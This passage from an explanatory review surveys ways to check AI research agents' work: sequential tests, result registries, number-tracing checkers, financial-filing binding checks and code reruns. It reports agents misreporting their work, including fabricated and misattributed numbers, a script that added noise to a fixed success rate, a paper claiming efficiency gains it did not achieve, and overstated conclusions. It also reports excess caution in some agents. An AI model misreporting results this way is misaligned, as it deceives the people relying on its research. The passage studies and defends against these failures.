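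| How factors are accepted | Simple script proposes | Language model proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed referee | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary 5% test, repeated daily until the factor passes | 86.2 | 37.4 |
| Betting test with a bar that drops over time | 105.2 | 43.5 |
| No test, accepted after 126 trading days | 196.0 | 78.0 |

A better proposer reduced false acceptances under the weak procedures, but never to the referee's level. In simulated markets with known answers, the referee accepted no false factors. But the size of its advantage on the real data depends on how a false acceptance is defined. If each type of factor must earn enough to cover its own trading costs, the script's false acceptances rise to 96 under the referee and 180 to 276 under the other procedures.

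Much of the benefit seems to come from separating the two jobs and correcting for the number of tests, and less from the betting method. Qu and colleagues also tried a conventional test, which they applied once to each factor 500 trading days after submission and corrected for multiple testing. With four types of factor, this test produced 16.4 false acceptances per run, fairly close to the referee's 11.7. With nine types, many of which had small real effects, it produced 41.4, while the referee produced 9.8.

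Waiting for new evidence costs the investor money. The referee typically took about 500 trading days to accept a good factor, and the investor earns nothing from the factor during that time. The wait is roughly proportional to σ²/μ², where μ and σ are the average and spread of the factor's daily correlation, so a factor half as strong takes about four times as long. The portfolio built from accepted factors had a lower risk-adjusted return than one built with no test. The guarantee also assumes that the proposer has no information about the future. A language model trained on text from the test years might have some, so the guarantee doesn't cover the results with a language model.

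An outside test can also avoid the excessive caution that Liu's added sentence produced in some agents. In an exploratory analysis, Liu let the agents build forecasts under the original instructions, then applied a fixed test to months they had not seen. The test gave at most 5% false positives and detected 25 to 28% of the 1% signals. That is less than the 45% Opus detected with the added sentence, but more than Sol's 6% and Terra's 15%.

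The same idea can be applied to a series of different tests when new data doesn't arrive every day. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that does this. An agent derives a consequence of the main hypothesis, designs an experiment that could contradict it, and obtains a p-value. A fixed procedure converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, and then combines the e-values.

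One standard formula for converting a p-value to an e-value is 1/(2√p). If three tests gave p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.5, their e-values would be 2.5, 5 and 0.71, which multiply to 8.8. This is below the 20 needed for a 5% false-positive rate. Without the third test the product would be 12.5. Because an unsuccessful test lowers the product, the procedure has to include every test the agent ran. The p-values must also be valid, since an error from an unsuitable test carries into the combined result.

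### Trying to refute the claim first

Fa and Culjak argue that agents should focus on the tests most likely to refute a claim before anyone treats it as a finding. Researchers have always known they should do this, but a serious attempt at refutation took time away from writing the paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the best objections to it just as easily. Fa and Culjak would therefore treat a result as incomplete until it comes with its strongest attempted refutation. They also want journals to require code that reviewers can run, so that a reviewer's own agent can try to refute the main claim.

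In the invented classifier example, the agent would first tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, since unequal tuning is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gain. Running more seeds with the untuned baseline would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't rule out that explanation.

Fa and Culjak's paper states a position and doesn't test whether the approach reduces false findings. They regard POPPER as evidence that the approach is feasible, because POPPER performed about as well as expert bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases, and further analysis of the same data may not be able to distinguish cause from coincidence. In one of POPPER's own false positives, the agent found a significant genetic association in one type of white blood cell and took it as support for a false hypothesis. Fa and Culjak therefore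 want agents to design new experiments whose results would differ depending on which explanation is true.

An agent that chooses its own refutation tests can choose ones that are easy to pass. A test with three seeds would rarely refute anything, so a claim that survives it gains little support. Running too many tests can cause the opposite error, because one may contradict a true claim by chance. Like a rule for support, a rule for refutation therefore needs a test able to detect the problem, a threshold chosen beforehand, and a correction for the number of tests.

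## Tracing every reported number to a measurement

Even a good rule for verdicts can give the wrong answer if its numbers come from the wrong run. A result registry guards against this by requiring every number in a paper to match a stored measurement. This can catch invented numbers fairly easily, but in one large set of agent-written papers, most of the unsupported numbers researchers found were real measurements of something else. A useful check must therefore also trace where each number came from.

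### How AutoResearchClaw's registry works

Liu and colleagues built the registry around conditions, the set-ups that an experiment compares. The system follows five steps:

1. It stores the mean, the standard deviation and the individual seed values for each condition.
2. Before drafting, it fills the paper's results tables from the registry and gives them to the writing agent.
3. After drafting, a program extracts every number from the text.
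4. The program looks for each number among the values stored for the relevant condition.
5. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the program rejects the whole paper. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.

The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it. The experiment code reports its results through a module it can't edit. The code also has no network access while the experiments run, so it can't download ready-made results.

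For the invented classifier example, the registry might contain these accuracies, in percent:

| Condition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 0.2 |
| New method | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 0.8 |

If the abstract reports 92.1% for the new method, the program finds no match and rejects the paper. If it reports 90.6% for the baseline, the program also catches the error, because it matches numbers within each condition and 90.6 is registered under a different one. But a draft that gives the new method's average as 91.1% could pass, because the registry holds that value for the new method's third seed. To catch this error, the program would also have to recognise that the sentence describes an average.

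The average gain of 0.4 points creates the opposite problem. It is the difference between two stored means, so a program that looked only for stored values would reject a correct sentence about it. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) avoids this by giving every number a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw results. The system reruns the recipes whenever a writing agent edits the paper.

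The registry does seem to prevent fabrication, since invented values appeared in Liu and colleagues' ablation only when they had switched it off.

Ifargan and colleagues described a forerunner of this approach, data-to-paper, in the medical journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to Yang and colleagues, data-to-paper turns an annotated dataset into a manuscript under human oversight, and a program traces the manuscript's information back to its source.

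In Yang and colleagues' own system, ARIS, the reviewing model checks each quantitative claim against the raw results and the configuration files. It then gives the claim a status, such as exact match, acceptable rounding, number mismatch, configuration mismatch or missing evidence. A configuration mismatch means that the settings in the paper differ from those in the experiment files, which a check against a registry of results alone could miss.

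ARIS also keeps a ledger that marks each experimental claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim can't count as fully supported if the experiment behind it failed an earlier integrity audit. But the audit is advisory, so a failure doesn't stop the project.

Checks like these have to match a sentence to a measurement after the agent has written it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose that agents record this link as they work. In their example, a draft reports an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points that the experiment log doesn't support. The record would connect the claim to the row and value it relies on. A verifier would then mark the claim as unsupported and show the claimed and measured values together. A reviewer could retrieve every unsupported claim without reading thousands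 of model calls. Yin and colleagues have not implemented or evaluated this design, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out.

### Real numbers from the wrong place

To find out how often unsupported numbers are made up, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's files, and could also open other files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, the annotator traced 158 to the right result and found 53 unsupported.

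Of those 53 numbers, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The other six had no source in the files. One paper gave its proposed method's error as 0.045, but that number was a standard deviation from a different ablation run. Another reported an error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs, but the value came from a run with a learned encoder.

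The 47 misattributed numbers make up 89% of the unsupported numbers in the sample, but the sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had certified. After Alfaqeeh and colleagues weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the benchmark's papers, the share was 81%.

Two of the researchers, not outside experts, did the labelling. Both labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, after the first annotator had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Agreement before those corrections was noticeably lower. The first annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five labels, all to "wrong source", so the original labelling had, if anything, been too generous in calling numbers traceable.

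The most obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported value. This test accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also deliberately created wrong numbers by slightly changing reported values, and the test accepted 88% of them. It accepts so many because an agent's result files contain enough numbers that almost any value appears somewhere.

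### Checking the source as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that tests each number's value and context without using a language model. It searches only machine-written result files, because a number in the agent's notes or code isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. It also skips whole numbers, most of which are counts or years, so it can't catch a paper that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine.

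The checker begins with the value. A stored value u matches a reported number v with d decimal places if u rounds to v, which means that

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d).

For percentages, it also tries 100 × u, so a stored 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%.

It then compares the words around the reported number with the words that label the stored value. Let C be the set of words in the surrounding text, or in the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. Let E be the set of words in the stored value's label and file path. The context score is

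|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator stops a generic label from scoring well just because it is long. Suppose the paper's text has 16 relevant words, the label has 13, and they share four. Together they contain 25 different words, so the score is 4/(5 × 4), or 0.20. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

A number can still get a good score by coincidence, so the checker also tests ten decoys. These are false versions of the number, made by moving it up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.8749, they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker scores each decoy in the same way and calculates

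p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11.

The real number is certified only if p is at most 0.1, which means it has to beat all ten decoys. If it does, p is 1/11, or about 0.09, but if it beats only nine, p rises to 0.18.

For example, one paper in the sample reports that a quantum system's "half-chain entropy" rises to 0.8749 bits. Two stored values match, and the better match is 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Its context score is 0.38 and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number.

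Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that takes raw sensor data. This value matches 24 stored entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match is a training setting, and its context score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the checker doesn't certify the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed that threshold before labelling any numbers. Human annotators agreed with the checker in both cases, labelling the first number traceable and the second as coming from the wrong source.

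### How well the checker works

The table compares the full checker with simpler versions and with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5. The verifier received the labelling guide, the text from the paper and the three best matches.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Decoy numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87% |
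| Value and context score | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Full checker, with decoy test | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
| LLM verifier | 150 | 19 | – |

The full checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable (92%, 95% interval 84 to 97%). On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The context score provides nearly all the protection against misattribution. The decoy test removed only one more unsupported number, and it also removed 17 traceable ones. It is more useful against invented numbers, where it cut the share of false values accepted from 19% to 1.3%.

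The checker also certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, after weighting. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable (57% in the papers set aside and 72% in the others), so a reader who treated uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, the right entry fell just short of the required context score, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words lowered the overlap. For 18, another entry scored higher, often a line from a log. The remaining six came from dense tables of similar results, where the decoys matched equally well.

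The LLM verifier accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with the checker's seven, but it also accepted almost twice as many traceable ones. On the 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods, the LLM verifier accepted 91 traceable numbers and the checker accepted 51, while the share of accepted numbers that were traceable was 89% for each method.

The checker also costs almost nothing to rerun, always gives the same answer, and shows the evidence for each number it certifies. The LLM verifier depended on it to find the candidate matches that the verifier judged. The two methods work well together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 numbers, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the LLM to sort the rest for human review.

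They then ran the checker on 99 submissions containing 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 14%, although the benchmark's judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria per paper to the tracing of numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it mainly checked headline results and that Opus had reported these correctly.

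The certified shares probably also reflect how clearly each agent labels its files. If 92% of the checker's certifications are correct, it must have found at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers (0.76 × 0.92), about twice its average rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the checker works equally well on every agent, because in the labelled sample it certified about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But they had chosen that sample so that about 40% of it was certified, which could hide a difference between agents. Clear labels are still valuable, because they make a paper easier to check.

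Misattributed numbers may be simpler to prevent than to detect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that most of the misattribution would disappear if agents inserted values directly from their result files instead of retyping them. AutoResearchClaw already does this for its tables, but its writing agent writes the numbers in the surrounding text itself.

### The same error in financial reports

Agents that read company filings make similar mistakes. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three agents 540 questions about 2,163 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in a filing but is the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

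Zhu and colleagues give each numerical claim three separate verdicts. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the number belongs to the company or group, quantity, period and unit that the claim describes. The support check tests whether the cited document is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. When a claim passes the value check but fails the binding check, they call the error "right number, wrong account".

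| Agent | Pass the value check | Pass the binding check | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

These errors account for 68 to 82% of each agent's failed claims. Questions about group holdings were the hardest. About 91% of the claims on those questions passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. In half of the resulting errors, the agent had reported one firm's shares as the group's total.

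"Right number, wrong account" is a broader category than misattribution because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, its share of failed claims falls to 54 to 72%. The rates also depend on the scoring program. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the program's bugs, Claude's pass rate on the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. A financial analyst later reviewed a sample of claims, and those judgements put the overall pass rate at 88.0%, close to the corrected program's 90.6%.

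Financial filings also have formal rules about what each number means, such as which firms count towards a group's total. A research agent's result files usually have only the labels the agent wrote, so the meaning of a number in a research paper is probably harder to check.

### Rerunning the code

A number can match a clearly labelled entry and still not come from the experiment the paper describes, because the code did something else. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a coding agent to check the code as well. The agent extracts the numerical results and figure labels from a paper and compares them with the code and logs. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the code. It then marks the claim as verified, one of three kinds of fabrication, or impossible to check because the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient.

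They applied this method to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. They verified half of the claims, found 28.8% impossible to check, and counted 21.2% as fabrication. Their definition of fabrication includes any mismatch between the paper and the code. In 16.8% of all claims, the code didn't carry out the procedure that the paper described, and in 1.4% it used different data. The reported result conflicted with the logs or with a rerun in only 3.0% of all claims, and some of those may be misattributed numbers.

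One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, with a spread of 4.5 points. The paper defined success as reaching a goal within a limited number of steps. But the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85 instead of measuring this. If the script logged its output, a registry would store the number and accept it. AutoResearchClaw separately checks for hard-coded metrics before it runs the experiments.

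The detections seem reliable, but the method misses cases. With Claude Code as the coding agent, it reported 144 fabrications in 30 papers, and human experts confirmed 142. With OpenAI's Codex, it reported 337 in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms, so the 21.2% is probably too low for these papers.

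It isn't a good estimate for current agents, though, because most of the papers came from 2024 and 2025 systems and submissions. In papers from FARS, a research system released in 2026, only 0.4% of claims counted as fabrication.

### What a traced number leaves open

Tracing a number shows that a measurement exists, but not that the paper reports the evidence fairly. For instance, the selective sentence about dataset G would pass because the check covers only the numbers in the paper, not the other nine results. A registry could help expose the omission if a program also listed the stored results that the paper leaves out.

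The same limit applies to lucky reruns like those in Epoch AI's test, since the best score is still a real measurement. AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation paper passed its numeric check with eight identical zeros that couldn't answer the question. Fa and Culjak's agent found a tiny link between vitamin D and depression, and a trivial effect like that can also be fully traced to a measurement.

The words around a correct number can also overstate the finding. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an earlier evaluation of the AI Scientist. The agent's task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new training schedule increased both accuracy and computation, but the agent's paper still claimed improved training efficiency and gave the accuracy as its main evidence. A registry could confirm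 the accuracy without detecting that the experiment had missed its goal.

Tracing might make agents word their claims more carefully, because the writing agent can see the value for each seed and the spread. It could also make overstated conclusions more convincing if readers assume the conclusions have been verified because the numbers have.

Nguyen and Bagci offer some evidence from ScientistCrew, their system of 30 specialist agents that write papers about finished experiments. Two people audited two of its papers and three papers by a single coding agent that worked without these checks. They examined 618 numbers and found one error, in a paper by the single agent. They also found five sentences that claimed more than the experiments had tested, three in ScientistCrew's papers and two in the single agent's. One ScientistCrew abstract said that label noise "lowers the accuracy of linear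 classifiers", but the experiments had tested only one, logistic regression.

This comparison shows that papers can overstate their findings even when every number in them is correct. It doesn't measure how tracing affects wording, because the two systems differ in many ways and the sample is tiny.

ScientistCrew already had a claim auditor, which compared each sentence with a ledger of claims that the data supported. The auditor had accepted the sentence about linear classifiers because that sentence was linked to a supported claim about logistic regression. So Nguyen and Bagci added a list of what each study had not tested. A program now rejects a sentence that uses a term from the list unless the sentence cites other work, presents the term as a limit, or names what the study did test.

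With these rules, the auditor caught four of the five overstated sentences, up from three, and flagged 21 of 173 acceptable sentences, down from 24. These results are probably optimistic because Nguyen and Bagci wrote the rules after seeing the errors. The program also can't catch a broad term that isn't on the list.

In another ScientistCrew paper, a new image-segmentation method gained less than one point, and the gain was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The abstract reported this. But the system also tests comparisons statistically and rejects any claim of significance with a p-value above 0.05, so the restraint may come more from that rule than from number tracing.

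A direct test would give the same writing model the same weak results with and without a registry. Readers who didn't know which version they had could count the conclusions that went beyond the results. In their ablation, Liu and colleagues generated papers with and without verification, but their manual audit looked for fabricated values, not overstated conclusions.
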